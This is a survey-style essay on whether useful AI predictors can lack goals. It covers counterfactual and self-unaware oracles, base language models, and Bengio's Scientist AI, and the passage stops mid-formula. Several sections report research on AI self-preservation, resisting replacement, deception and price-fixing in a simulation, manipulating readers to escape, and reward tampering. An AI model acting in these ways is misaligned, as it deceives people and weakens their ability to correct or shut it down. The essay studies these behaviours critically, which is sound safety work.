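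In the first study, 41 of 100 participants took only Box B when they thought an AI had made a prediction, compared with 26 of 100 when they thought a random wheel had filled the box. In the second study, 42 to 45 per cent did so with the AI and about 15 per cent without it. Believing that a prediction has been made seems to matter more than believing that a machine made it, because predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect than AI predictions in written scenarios about things like job interviews.

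None of the studies involved real prediction. In the last one, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result after each. The supposed AI always predicted "only Box B" for some participants and "both boxes" for the others. Its overall accuracy still rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent.

Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, but the payoffs are a more ordinary explanation for much of it. Accuracy rose mainly in the group for whom the AI always predicted both boxes. Box B was always empty for these people, so anyone who took it alone got nothing and had a good reason to take both next time. The prediction caused its own success through the money as much as through any authority the AI had. A fixed guess with no model behind it became more accurate because people adapted to it, so an improving record doesn't show that a predictor is getting better at forecasting or trying to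 influence anyone.

### Predicting and deciding

Philosophers draw a related distinction between predicting what one will do and deciding to do it. *Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi, 2026) contrasts a player who expects to lose a match with one who decides to throw it. Both believe they will lose, but they have answered different questions. The first asked *whether she will* lose and looked at evidence such as her opponent's strength. The second asked *whether to* lose and considered what she would gain by losing.

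Hieronymi argues that the two questions remain distinct even when the answer to one is certain. In her example, neuroscientists put a chip in your brain and assure you that it will make you decide to go for a walk. You can confidently predict the walk, but you still have to decide to take it, for reasons such as fresh air. She also argues that predictions can properly inform decisions, so predicting and deciding don't belong to separate points of view.

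A weather forecaster only has to predict whether it will rain. In the bank example, evidence about the savers shows that 0.10 and 0.98 would each be correct if published, but not which one to publish. A system that chooses between them by comparing the resulting worlds is making a decision as well as a prediction, even if its only output is a probability.

Designers could have the system choose the self-consistent forecast that is best for people, a possibility that Oesterheld and colleagues mention. This would save the bank, but the system would then be an agent with a goal that people want it to have, as the matching-goals claim requires. If it chose the most accurate forecast instead, it would be an agent with a goal that hardly anyone would want. A system that publishes whichever forecast its search reaches first can still have no goals, but whether the bank survives then depends on where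 the search starts. Somebody could choose the starting point with the savers in mind, but the good goal would then belong to that person. People could also avoid having to choose between forecasts by asking only what would happen if nobody heard the forecast.

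## A forecaster that assumes its answer will not be read

The idea of forecasting what would happen if nobody heard the forecast came up in 2012, in the comments on Muehlhauser's taxonomy of oracles. One commenter suggested adding a random number generator to the predictor so that it would occasionally decline to answer and tell people to try again tomorrow. Its forecasts would always describe what happens when it declines. The person who had pointed out the feedback problem a year earlier admitted they had never thought of this simple solution.

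Even if the forecaster assumes that its answer will not be read, people would run it again the next day, and its forecast would have to account for what they heard then. To fix this flaw, one commenter proposed a machine with no backup copies that would occasionally delete itself instead of answering.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, developed the idea into a design they call the counterfactual oracle. They assumed the worst about the machine: it is arbitrarily intelligent, it wants reward, and at least one of its possible messages would persuade people to release it. The design works like this:

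1. Someone asks about a quantity *F*, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle outputs a number *o*.
2. Usually, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer only afterwards.
3. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" happens and nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits to find out the true value of *F*, then rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The reward is

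*R* = *I* × *S(F, o)*,

where *I* is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, and *S* is a proper scoring rule such as −(*F* − *o*)². The oracle gets the most reward on average by reporting the expected value of *F* given an erasure. An answer that nobody reads can't affect *F*, so the scoring rule rewards honesty again. Manipulating readers earns nothing, because the oracle has already received its zero by the time it has any.

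In the bank example, suppose savers stay calm if they hear no forecast. The oracle then reports a 0.10 chance of a run instead of the self-fulfilling 0.98. In the crime example, the police stay away if they hear no forecast, so the oracle reports a 0.9 chance of crime, which gives them the warning they need.

A counterfactual forecast can still do damage. If rumours had already raised the chance of a bank run to 0.6, the oracle would report 0.6, savers would rush to withdraw their money, and the chance would rise to 0.98. The oracle would have caused the run without choosing its forecast for that purpose.

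Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a forecast, the company earned 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network learned only from forecasts that were erased before anyone read them, and its error in those cases fell to zero. Its error on published forecasts stayed above zero because it was predicting what companies would earn if nobody saw the forecast. For this company, a published forecast of 10.5 would have been correct.

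### Whether the oracle still has a goal

This oracle tries to maximise a reward, so it isn't an example of a beneficial AI without goals. But Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, showed that the reward isn't necessary. A plain sequence predictor can receive a special symbol in its data whenever an erasure happens. To make a forecast, it works out what would come next if the symbol had just appeared, whether or not it has. If no information leaks out, the forecast doesn't affect the probability of any outcome after an erasure, so the predictor has no set of self-consistent forecasts to choose from.

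A predictor that assumes its answer will not be read does better on Kenton and colleagues' causal test than a search for a self-consistent forecast. The search would change its answer if a low published forecast began to calm savers more. The counterfactual forecast would stay at 0.10, because it depends only on what savers do when they hear no forecast.

It remains unclear whether training would produce this predictor. In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai (2019) explains that with current methods, the design amounts to training the system continually on a random sample of the questions people ask it. Questions are selected for training after the system answers them, so it can't behave well only during training. But in the discussion that followed, Dai recognised that a system trying to match the true outcome and one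 trying to get a good score could behave identically until the second had a chance to tamper with the grading machinery.

Asking a forecaster about an imaginary situation doesn't guarantee that it will ignore the real one either. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes (2023) compare such a forecaster to someone who is asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight and picks the answer that will impress their friends. They argue that a counterfactual oracle is safe only if it is "consequence-blind", meaning that it ignores every connection between its answer and the world. They think this property is unlikely to arise by default, and they don't know how to make it more likely.

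Erasures also have a practical drawback, because people must sometimes go without an answer and still find out what happens. After an erasure, the police would go a day without a warning, and people who had asked whether a medical treatment will work would have to test it anyway. They also can't ask a second oracle the same question, since the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. Rubi and Johannes expect that people would be tempted to ask again, perhaps in different words.

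*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) avoids this problem by having erasures happen only in the model the machine uses for planning. The police would always get their warning, but the machine's model would have to accurately describe a situation that never occurs.

### An oracle that doesn't know it exists

*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (Byrnes, 2019) proposed removing the oracle's knowledge of itself instead. The oracle would build a model of the world by predicting hidden parts of its data, such as everything on the internet. This model could include computers and AI projects, but would not identify any of them as the oracle. For example, it might include news reports about an AI running on a certain supercomputer in Mexico, but not that the oracle is that AI.

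Users would get answers from such an oracle by writing an ordinary program to search its model for the most probable scenario that fits a description, such as someone discovering a cure for cancer in the next ten years. They would need the program because the oracle would not understand a question as addressed to it. The search might find a scenario in which a scientist combines immune therapy X with blood therapy Y, and the users could then try this combination themselves. The program ranks scenarios by their probability, not by what will happen when users read them, so the search doesn't give the oracle a goal about the world.

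If the cure worked, the oracle would become famous. If someone then asked it about Alzheimer's disease, it might predict that scientists in Mexico would get a treatment from their oracle. Byrnes therefore suggested adding to the description that the discoverers have no access to any AI oracles, which would make the search produce another kind of counterfactual forecast.

One commenter doubted that anyone could build a self-unaware oracle, because knowing that you affect the world often helps you predict it. They also didn't see how anyone could tell in advance whether a system would learn that it affects the world. Byrnes had given Solomonoff induction as an example of a self-unaware system, but conceded that this wasn't obvious, since the programs that the induction finds might be self-aware.

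Another commenter thought it would be very hard to remove every trace of the oracle's influence from its data. A company they had worked for removed personal details from customer data well enough to meet the legal standard, but found it could still narrow any customer's identity down to about three people. Byrnes replied that the oracle could read about its effects as long as it had no record of its own calculations to connect them to. He considered keeping that record out of the model a computer security problem. Rubi and Johannes like the idea of an oracle that is unaware of itself, but warn that it might infer its existence from something as simple as the fact that machines can make predictions.

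Byrnes soon described a way his idea could fail. According to *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* (2019), a predictor that people use interactively may include those interactions in its model of the world and begin to give manipulative answers. He also came to think that self-unawareness was unnecessary and might make the predictor worse, because a system benefits from knowing how it formed its beliefs.

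Byrnes has suggested a less demanding alternative, an oracle that searches its model for a fixed number of steps and prints its best guess without considering what the answer will cause. The oracle could know that it exists, as long as its procedure never used that knowledge to choose an answer. He considers it an open question how to build one.

Even then, people might select for oracles with harmful effects. One commenter imagined many forecasting projects, some of whose forecasts happen to be biased in ways that help the projects survive. Over time, the others would be more likely to shut down, leaving mostly biased oracles. As in the weather office example, the selection would depend on the forecasts' effects even though no oracle considered them.

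### Searching for a cure

An oracle can still return a terrible answer without any aim of deceiving anyone. Byrnes imagined asking for the most probable scenario in which "cancer is cured" and getting one in which a plague kills everyone. The users reject it and ask for the next most probable scenario. This one sounds much better, but it also involves a plague, which the description leaves out as an irrelevant detail.

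Byrnes wasn't very worried, because the oracle would be predicting what ordinary people might plausibly do. Users could reject very unlikely scenarios and ask how a treatment works and how it would affect people's lifespans. The answers might be wrong, but they wouldn't be aimed at getting the treatment approved.

This works best for discoveries that people were likely to make soon anyway. In a discussion of Byrnes's next post, a critic objected that curing Alzheimer's is hard, so the machine would need to search through many possibilities, which makes strange and harmful solutions more likely. When a problem is harder, a scenario is also more likely to fit the users' description without solving the problem. Suppose that within ten years, the chance that someone announces a real cure is 1 in 10,000, and the chance that someone announces a cure that later proves worthless is 1 in 1,000. If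 the users ask for a scenario in which someone announces a cure, the cure is ten times as likely to be worthless as real. They would have to describe what they want more carefully and then test the result.

### What the forecasts are worth

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (2026), Heitzig objects that the counterfactual forecast "describes the wrong world". The forecast assumes that you never learn the answer, which is false once you have read it.

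Whether this matters depends on why you asked. The police want to know what will happen if they do nothing, so they need a forecast for a world without a warning. Someone deciding whether to invest in the fictional company wants to know what it will actually earn, and the forecast of 6 is too low because publishing it raises the profit to 7.8.

Heitzig proposes reporting a range instead. A fixed rule picks the smallest set of values that remains correct even if readers narrow it down and act on only part of it. If higher forecasts never lower the outcome, and some technical conditions hold, the range runs from the forecast for a world without an answer to the self-consistent forecast reached by repeatedly updating it. For the company, the range would be 6 to 10.5. In the bank example, the answer would be just 0.10. The crime example doesn't meet the first condition, and its range would be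 0.1 to 0.9. The rule leaves the oracle no choice about what to report, but it sometimes makes the answer much less informative.

Counterfactual forecasts also become less useful as people depend on them more. A commenter in the 2012 discussion imagined governments and businesses relying on predictors so heavily that every forecast would predict an economic crash without the predictors. Such forecasts might be true, but they wouldn't help anyone decide what to do.

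If the question is about a world in which the oracle never existed, Rubi and Johannes point out that people in that world would have a reason to build another one. The question could rule out all oracles, but then it would describe a world very different from ours. Such a world might still produce useful research on AI safety, but not good policies for delaying the release of powerful AI. Nobody could train an oracle on what happened in an imagined world, either. They suggest imagining that a simpler oracle with fixed answers has replaced the original, which would be closer to the real world.

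The design could also fail if there are several oracles. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will read its own forecast, but expects people to read the other's. The two oracles can settle only on self-consistent forecasts. In the company example, if investors react the same way to either oracle's forecast, both oracles would forecast 10.5 instead of 6. In the bank example, both could settle on 0.98, each correctly expecting savers to panic at the other's forecast.

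A commenter on Dai's post suggested that the owners could prevent this by using the same random numbers, so that all the oracles' answers disappeared together. Rival companies would have to agree to this and sometimes go without forecasts at the same time. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 version of the idea makes it a condition on training, but they leave the safety of several interacting predictors to future work.

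A counterfactual forecaster could still do a lot of good while such forecasts are rare, especially when people want to prevent what it predicts. A health service that learned where an epidemic would spread if it did nothing could send vaccines there. The forecaster's knowledge would help even if it had no goal of saving lives or even of being believed. If training produced this predictor, it would refute the universal reading of the matching-goals claim, that every beneficial AI has at least one goal that people would want it to have. But the health service would still have to want to save lives, and as forecasters became more common, their owners would have to cooperate to keep the answers useful.

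## Language models trained to predict text

Base models, which are language models trained only to predict text, are the closest systems built so far to the predictor in the counterexample. They contain far more knowledge than Cyc, and unlike Solomonoff induction, they run on real computers. Companies usually make AI assistants by training base models further for human approval and success at tasks. Most claims about the goals of "language models" are about these assistants and may not be true of base models.

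### One prediction and its loss

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose a training document begins "After the storm, the power was". The model gives 0.50 to "out", 0.20 to "back" and 0.10 to "restored", and spreads the rest over thousands of other tokens. The next word in the document is "out", so the model's loss is

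−ln 0.50 = 0.69.

If the next word had been "back", the loss would have been −ln 0.20 = 1.61. A method called gradient descent then changes the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the loss. If this raises the probability of "out" to 0.55, the loss on the same prediction falls to 0.60. Training repeats this step over billions or trillions of tokens. The loss is the same logarithmic penalty as before, so if half of all such sentences continue with "out", the model gets the lowest average loss by giving "out" a probability of 0.50.

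Guessing the next word well can take a lot of knowledge. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document containing the question "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. To continue it correctly, a model has to have learned long multiplication.

This training comes close to meeting Bengio and colleagues' condition that the effects of a system's outputs never influence which version is selected. The document stays the same whatever probability the model gives to "out". G. and Lindsey (2026) point out in *From Simulation to Enaction* that a model trained this way can't influence its future inputs, so it has no incentive to model the consequences of its outputs. The effects of outputs can still influence selection indirectly, because the web now contains text that earlier models wrote, and a company with several base models might keep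 the one whose assistants sell best.

### Writing as someone with goals

*From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that a base model treats instructions as text to complete. If you type "How do I reset my router?", it might continue with another question, because questions often come in lists.

Much of the text a language model learns from is by or about people who want things. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a base model continues a story about Linda, who asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job too, so he gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model has to represent what Linda and David each want and believe. Marks and colleagues compare the model to an author, who can write an ambitious character without wanting the character's job.

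Kenton and colleagues' causal test distinguishes David from the model. David chooses his words for their effect on Linda's chances. If the story said that the company ignores references, a lukewarm one would be pointless, and a good model would probably have him do something else. So David behaves like an agent inside the story. But the model's output depends on what is likely to come next in the text, not on how the text will affect its readers. Even if the story were going to inspire a wave of office sabotage, the model would give each word the same probability.

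The text can still do harm. If someone gives a base model the first half of a blackmail letter, a good prediction of the second half is a threat. *From Tokens To Agents* adds that base models often produce misinformation and toxic text because they reproduce whatever patterns are in their data.

The danger grows if someone connects the model to an email program or a computer's command line, much as Tallinn imagined connecting a tool AI to the internet. Suppose the prompt describes a skilled thief at a keyboard, and a short program carries out every command the model writes for the thief. The thief will use a certain command if the prompt describes it as emptying a bank account, but will try another if the prompt describes it as only printing the balance. Under the causal test, the model, prompt and program together would therefore count as an agent with the thief's goals, even though the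 model alone would not.

The same method can produce a helpful character. According to Marks and colleagues, researchers in 2021 gave a base model a text that began with 14 conversations in which an assistant was helpful, and the model continued the next conversation in the same way. A defender of the matching-goals claim could say that the benefit comes from the assistant's good goals, even if the assistant is only a character. That seems fair for assistants, but a base model can also be useful without playing a character, for example by continuing a table of river levels.

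### Goal agnosticism

In a LessWrong *FAQ*, the pseudonymous writer porby argues that models like this can be "goal agnostic". Porby defines a goal-agnostic system as one that has no preferences about the outside world that it keeps regardless of its input. The system must also have a negligible chance of behaving like a dangerous, uncorrectable agent if you sample its behaviour at random.

Porby shows why both requirements are necessary by describing a machine with two programs and a switch that chooses between them. InertBot does nothing, and DevilBot tries to bring about the worst possible outcomes. The machine has no unconditional preferences, because what it pursues depends on the switch, but nobody would want it because it can run DevilBot. In a language model, the prompt is the switch. Porby compares the model to a machine whose switch has 10^500 positions, only one of which turns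 on DevilBot.

That number is only an illustration, and people don't choose prompts at random. Somebody who wants DevilBot will search for it, and a useful prompt may be closer to a dangerous one than a random prompt is. Porby accepts that a strong predictor will bring doom if people train or prompt it to predict only text that brings doom. But Porby claims that someone has to make a goal-agnostic system do bad things, whereas a powerful agent with a badly chosen goal does them by default.

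Porby sees two practical advantages in this. Predicting people's writing well requires working out what they mean, so users don't have to list everything they care about, the task that made Friendly AI look so hard. A model with no goals about the world also has no reason to hide how it works from researchers examining its internal calculations. Porby estimates about a 70 per cent chance that some roughly goal-agnostic design could safely provide abilities far beyond those of humans.

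### Predicting people without predicting AIs

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, asks how people could use a powerful predictor safely. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that you can't tell from a model's low loss what is going on inside it. The model might be a loose collection of rules of thumb, a model of the world, an agent trying to minimise its loss, or a deceptive agent seeking power. They write that if all you know about a model is that it learned to predict, you can't safely do anything with it.

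They then suppose that the language model is a predictor, and compare its training data to the view from a set of cameras. For a language model, the "camera" is the process that turns events in the world into text on the internet and then into training data. A prompt gives the model what the camera has already recorded. For example, you could show the model a researcher starting a project and ask what the camera will record at the researcher's desk a year later. To answer, the model has to predict a year of research.

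They thought this could be safe under the following conditions:

1. The model really is a predictor, and not an agent pretending to be one.
2. It makes each prediction as accurate as it can, and never makes a worse one in order to make later predictions easier.
3. It has a fixed idea of which physical cameras it is predicting. Otherwise it might give weight to other sources of its data, such as the simulated civilisations in Christiano's argument about Solomonoff induction.
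4. Users ask it to predict people doing difficult work in a world without AIs, now or in the future.

The last condition is there because the model may predict what a dangerous AI would write, without the user realising. Suppose someone asks for a brilliant solution to a famous problem, and the model assigns a 1 in 100 chance that any given paper on the subject is by an AI. An AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing something this good, and a person has a 1 in 10 million chance. The odds that the author is an AI are about 100 to 1. If the request were for an ordinary paper, which either could write, the chance of an AI author would be 1 in 100. So the better the work users ask for, the more likely they are to get a prediction of an AI's work, and that AI might have goals of its own. Hubinger and colleagues compare relying on such a prediction to trusting a person who is doing their best to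 imitate a malign superintelligence.

Telling the model that the author is human may not be enough, because anyone can type "by a human researcher" above a text. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between a diamond being in a vault and a camera showing one there. A user can specify only the second kind of fact, such as that those words appear above the text. The model may also draw inferences from the prompt that the user didn't foresee. For example, a model that has detailed information about Hubinger might infer that there has been an earthquake if the prompt says he has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area, where he grew up.

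Excluding AIs has become harder since 2023. Marks and colleagues suggest that assistants that express emotions may be copying earlier assistants whose conversations are in the training data. Even so, Hubinger and colleagues considered carefully prompting predictors the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work from language models. They also hoped that prediction was a simple enough objective for training to produce a real predictor.

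### The argument that prediction produces planners

The opposing case is that training a model to predict rich data will eventually produce a planner, because planning helps with prediction. A version that appeared on LessWrong in 2022 goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose a predictor learns only from past data, and nobody acts on its outputs during training. Training then never rewards it for manipulating anyone.
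2. If the predictor becomes general enough, it will still understand that people are going to act on its predictions later.
3. It became general only because that made its predictions more accurate. It already makes thousands of decisions a second about which inputs to attend to and which calculations to run, and training has shaped them all to serve accuracy.
4. When it becomes able to take over more computers or make the world more predictable, the natural continuation is to use those abilities for accuracy too.

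This resembles the Attention Director Argument but focuses on how a habit formed in training would generalise. Its author admitted that the last step isn't logically necessary and that no theorem supports it.

A critic replied that gradient descent builds a model gradually, so a complete planner would have to start as a half-formed one. A half-formed planner would sometimes mistake training for real use and shift a prediction to influence someone. Suppose the best probability for the correct word is 0.60 and the planner gives it 0.50 instead. Its loss rises from 0.51 to 0.69, and gradient descent weakens whatever caused the change. When the data are fixed, no later gain can make up for this increase, as it might in a system that learned from the effects of its predictions.

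When people use a language model, each word it writes becomes part of its next input, so it could make later words easier to predict by steering towards repetitive text. But in ordinary prediction training, the next input always comes from the document. Raising the probability of "the" to make the rest of the sentence easier to predict would only increase the model's loss.

The argument's proponent answered that a weak planner would predict honestly because it wouldn't know how to do anything better. By the time it was clever enough to do something else, it would also be clever enough to wait until training was over. The critic replied that the same reasoning would apply to a model that predicts perfectly in training and afterwards crashes or displays a picture of a paperclip. Such models are possible, but that isn't a reason to expect gradient descent to find one.

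The reply about half-formed planners is persuasive for any planning that changes predictions during training. It can't rule out a planner whose planning never changes them, because training can't correct what doesn't affect the loss. The variety of the data gives some further reason to doubt that such a planner would form. Suppose a model learns from games of chess and also of antichess, in which players try to lose all their pieces. If a preference for losing pieces affected its predictions of ordinary chess, those predictions would get worse and training would weaken the preference. A preference can survive training on stories, computer code, weather records and forum arguments only if it almost never affects the predictions. Nobody has shown that gradient descent would reach such a planner more easily than a better predictor, or that it couldn't reach one.

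### Training on approval and success

Companies train base models further in several stages, together called post-training. In one stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict the assistant's side of example conversations. This is still text prediction, but on text that people chose because it shows good behaviour.

The next stage often uses human approval. *From Tokens To Agents* describes a common method in which people rank different answers to the same question. A separate "reward model" learns from thousands of these rankings to score new answers. The language model then writes answers, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Direct preference optimisation uses the rankings without a reward model. In another kind of reinforcement learning, a program checks whether the answer is right, for example by running code that the model wrote.

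These methods have the same problem as the weather office that keeps whichever model leaves the public happiest. People approve of an answer partly because of its effect on them, so they may prefer a flattering answer to a true one. When a model learns by running commands and getting rewards for the results, training selects it for its effects on a computer, so the model and its training together count as an agent under the causal test.

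Marks and colleagues think that post-training mostly selects and refines one of the characters the base model could already play, which they call the Assistant. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter account of the same idea, describes the base model's performance of the Assistant as "pure roleplay". As evidence, Marks and colleagues cite models trained to write insecure code that nobody asked for, which also begin to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. This doesn't happen if the user's prompt in each training example asks for insecure code. They explain that training changes what sort of character the model takes the Assistant to be, since someone who secretly puts security holes in code is probably malicious, while someone who does so on request is just following instructions.

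They are unsure whether this explains everything an assistant does. On one view, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. On another, the model does have its own goals and plays the Assistant only when that serves them. If the operating-system view is right, a trained assistant is still partly a predictor, but it almost always predicts the same character. That character's goals then matter a great deal, as the matching-goals claim implies.

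G. and Lindsey found signs that post-training changes more than the choice of character. They measured entropy, which is near zero when a model gives almost all the probability to one next token and 0.69 when it splits the probability evenly between two. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model, had a median entropy of 0.02 on its own chat answers and 1.74 on ordinary web text. Its entropy was also lower on its own answers than on four other models' answers to the same questions. The base version of Llama showed almost no such difference. In OLMo-3-32B, whose developers released a version from each stage of training, the effect was essentially absent in the base model. It appeared after supervised fine-tuning, but only for text in the Assistant's part of a conversation, and later stages extended and strengthened it.

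The post-trained Llama also settled on a subject before it began to write. When asked 50 times to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, it chose the same few foods far more often than the base model did. Recognising its own words and deciding what to say next would both help an agent, since its outputs affect what it reads later. But neither is a goal about the world, and a model that predicts how the Assistant talks with very high confidence might show both.

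*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models (2025)* compared two versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small model, on 13 tasks that involve planning ahead. The instruction-trained version passed all 13, and the base version passed 54 per cent. The base version sometimes planned too, but badly. When writing code to compute a tetrahedral number, both versions prepared for the correct "2" several tokens early, but the base version also prepared for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign, the base version got the answer right. So some planning probably comes from prediction alone, as the 2022 argument implies. But this planning is about which tokens to write, and it can stay within that domain, like a chess program's planning about moves.

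### Experiments on self-preservation and deception

Marks and colleagues describe a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to run a business for maximum profit, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. Misconduct like this is not evidence about pure predictors, because Claude had been through extensive post-training and its instructions gave it a goal. For the same reason, good behaviour by a trained assistant doesn't show that predictors are safe.

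Perez and colleagues found an early sign in 2023 that later training matters. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B (2026)* reports that the models they tested expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback. This finding is based on questionnaire answers from models that are now old. According to the same paper, choosing to keep running in a made-up scenario also doesn't show that a model has any motive to preserve itself.

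In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) studied models' recommendations instead of asking them what they want. They gave 23 post-trained models 1,000 scenarios in which a slightly better AI system could replace an existing one. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the existing system and once as the replacement. They counted it as self-preservation if the model recommended keeping the existing system when in that role, but switching when it was the replacement. The rate of self-preservation was above 40 per cent for 13 of the 23 models, and ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4.

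A model would also argue for whichever side it was on if it were predicting what a character in that position would say, so a drive to survive isn't the only possible explanation. Some of the results fit this reading. One version of Qwen3 scored 77 per cent normally and 32 per cent when instructed to accept replacement. Migliarini and colleagues say that their measure doesn't reveal underlying motives. A low score can also mislead, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to be replaced by models with worse test results in a version of the test with real products. The study didn't include base models, so it can't show whether post-training caused the bias.

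*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) followed one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its post-training. Each version was given the same 76 tasks on topics such as avoiding shutdown, copying itself and hiding bad behaviour, and another AI judged whether its answers showed such reasoning. The rate was 25.0 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 38.2 per cent after training on preferences. It peaked at 46.1 per cent early in reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, then fell to 11.8 per cent by the end. So more training on success didn't steadily produce more of this reasoning. The exact rates are uncertain, because a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 69 per cent of answers on average, and 55 per cent at the peak. The study didn't test the base model.

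Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested base models and controlled what the models had read. They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One learned from ordinary web text and one from text without most discussion of AI. The other two learned from ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total and showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. The bad action would help with many goals, for example by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The table shows how often the base models chose the bad action.

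| What the model learned from | Scenarios like those in the invented documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed would choose the bad action half the time, so rates of 45 and 51 per cent are weak evidence of a tendency towards misconduct. The drop to 9 per cent, and to 6 per cent in scenarios that the invented documents didn't cover, is more striking. The simpler explanation for the drop is that the models predicted what an AI would do from what they had read about AIs, whereas a goal of staying switched on would be an odd explanation.

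The effect lasted through supervised fine-tuning and preference training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model also trained on text about well-behaved AIs. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling alignment, because writing about how AIs behave changes how later AIs behave. Bengio and colleagues want to avoid this kind of imitation by training a predictor to treat such writing as claims that somebody made. Tice and colleagues instead use it by adding good examples for the model to imitate. Their base model can predict that AIs will behave well without preferring that they do, so the good goals belong to the people who chose its training text.

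## The Scientist AI and its safety argument

A base model predicts what people would write, so it learns to reproduce their lies and threats along with their knowledge. Yoshua Bengio wants a predictor that instead estimates what is true. *AI Scientists* compared it to a pure physicist who reads everything and never does an experiment. It would produce theories but have no goals and take no actions. Bengio argued that people could get its benefits without first solving how to align an AI's goals with their own, which comes close to directly denying the matching-goals claim. Bengio later founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build the system, which he now calls the Scientist AI.

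### Intelligence without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the ways a system can act on the world. For example, someone with locked-in syndrome can be very intelligent but has no affordances. The paper argues that an AI needs all three to pose dangers such as escaping human control. The Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would affect the world only by giving people probabilities.

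The design has two components. A world model searches for theories that explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. They are separate because it's often much easier to describe how something works than to figure out what follows from it. The rules of Go fit in about a page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network. Once the world model has good theories, it can generate as many practice examples for the inference machine as the available computing power allows.

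The inference machine averages over all the plausible theories instead of picking one. Suppose two theories explain the evidence about a drug equally well, but the drug is harmless under one and kills 10 per cent of patients under the other. The machine should estimate a 5 per cent chance of death. An ordinary neural network could fit the same evidence with the harmless theory alone, and would then predict that the drug is safe.

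The paper calls a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. This is broader than having a goal about the world, because it includes, for example, a cancer-screening model whose training counts each cancer case twice. That model would report an 18 per cent chance of cancer when the true chance is 10 per cent. But it would report the same number whatever patients did with it, so it has no goal about the world.

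The design also tries to leave the system no choice in its answers. The theories and data normally determine a single correct probability. But the probability of *y* given *x* is the probability of both divided by the probability of *x*, so if *x* is impossible, the formula becomes zero divided by zero and any answer fits. A hidden agent could use this freedom to influence people, so the paper proposes rejecting such questions. This complicates forecasts that assume nobody will read them, because that assumption may contradict something the system has learned and therefore have probability zero.

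### From a claim to an answer

The 2025 proposal used no equations. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues give a mathematical safety argument, but it covers only the predictor, which comes in the middle of a longer process.

The process starts with labelling text. Nearly everything people have written goes into the training data as a record that somebody said it, with details such as the source and date. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements appear in the data as facts. A false claim on a flat-earth website therefore becomes a true record that the website made the claim.

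The predictor then learns to explain these records. Whenever it explains why someone claimed X, it has to consider "X is true" as one possible cause. Suppose the predictor gives a new drug a 20 per cent chance of working, and the company then announces that it works. If the company would say this 95 per cent of the time with a working drug and 80 per cent of the time with a useless one, the announcement raises the chance only to 23 per cent. If a trial then produces a result that is 16 times as likely with a working drug as with a useless one, the chance rises to 83 per cent. A base model continuing the company's press release would probably praise the drug instead of estimating whether it works.

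Bengio and colleagues write the ideal answer as *Pₙ(y | x)*, the Bayesian posterior for *y* given *x*, all *n* records in the data and a prior that favors simple theories. It resembles Solomonoff's mixture, with causal theories about the world in place of programs that print bits. The real predictor's answer, *Q(y | x)*, only approximates it. To improve the approximation, a component called the Explainer can suggest intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the predictor estimates how likely each is to be true.

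Finally, ordinary code called the scaffold decides whether to release the answer. It uses the predictor as a guardrail, by asking how likely some harm *H* is if the answer goes out and how likely it is otherwise. It withholds the answer if

logit *Q(H* | answer released) − logit *Q(H* | answer withheld) ≥ *α*,

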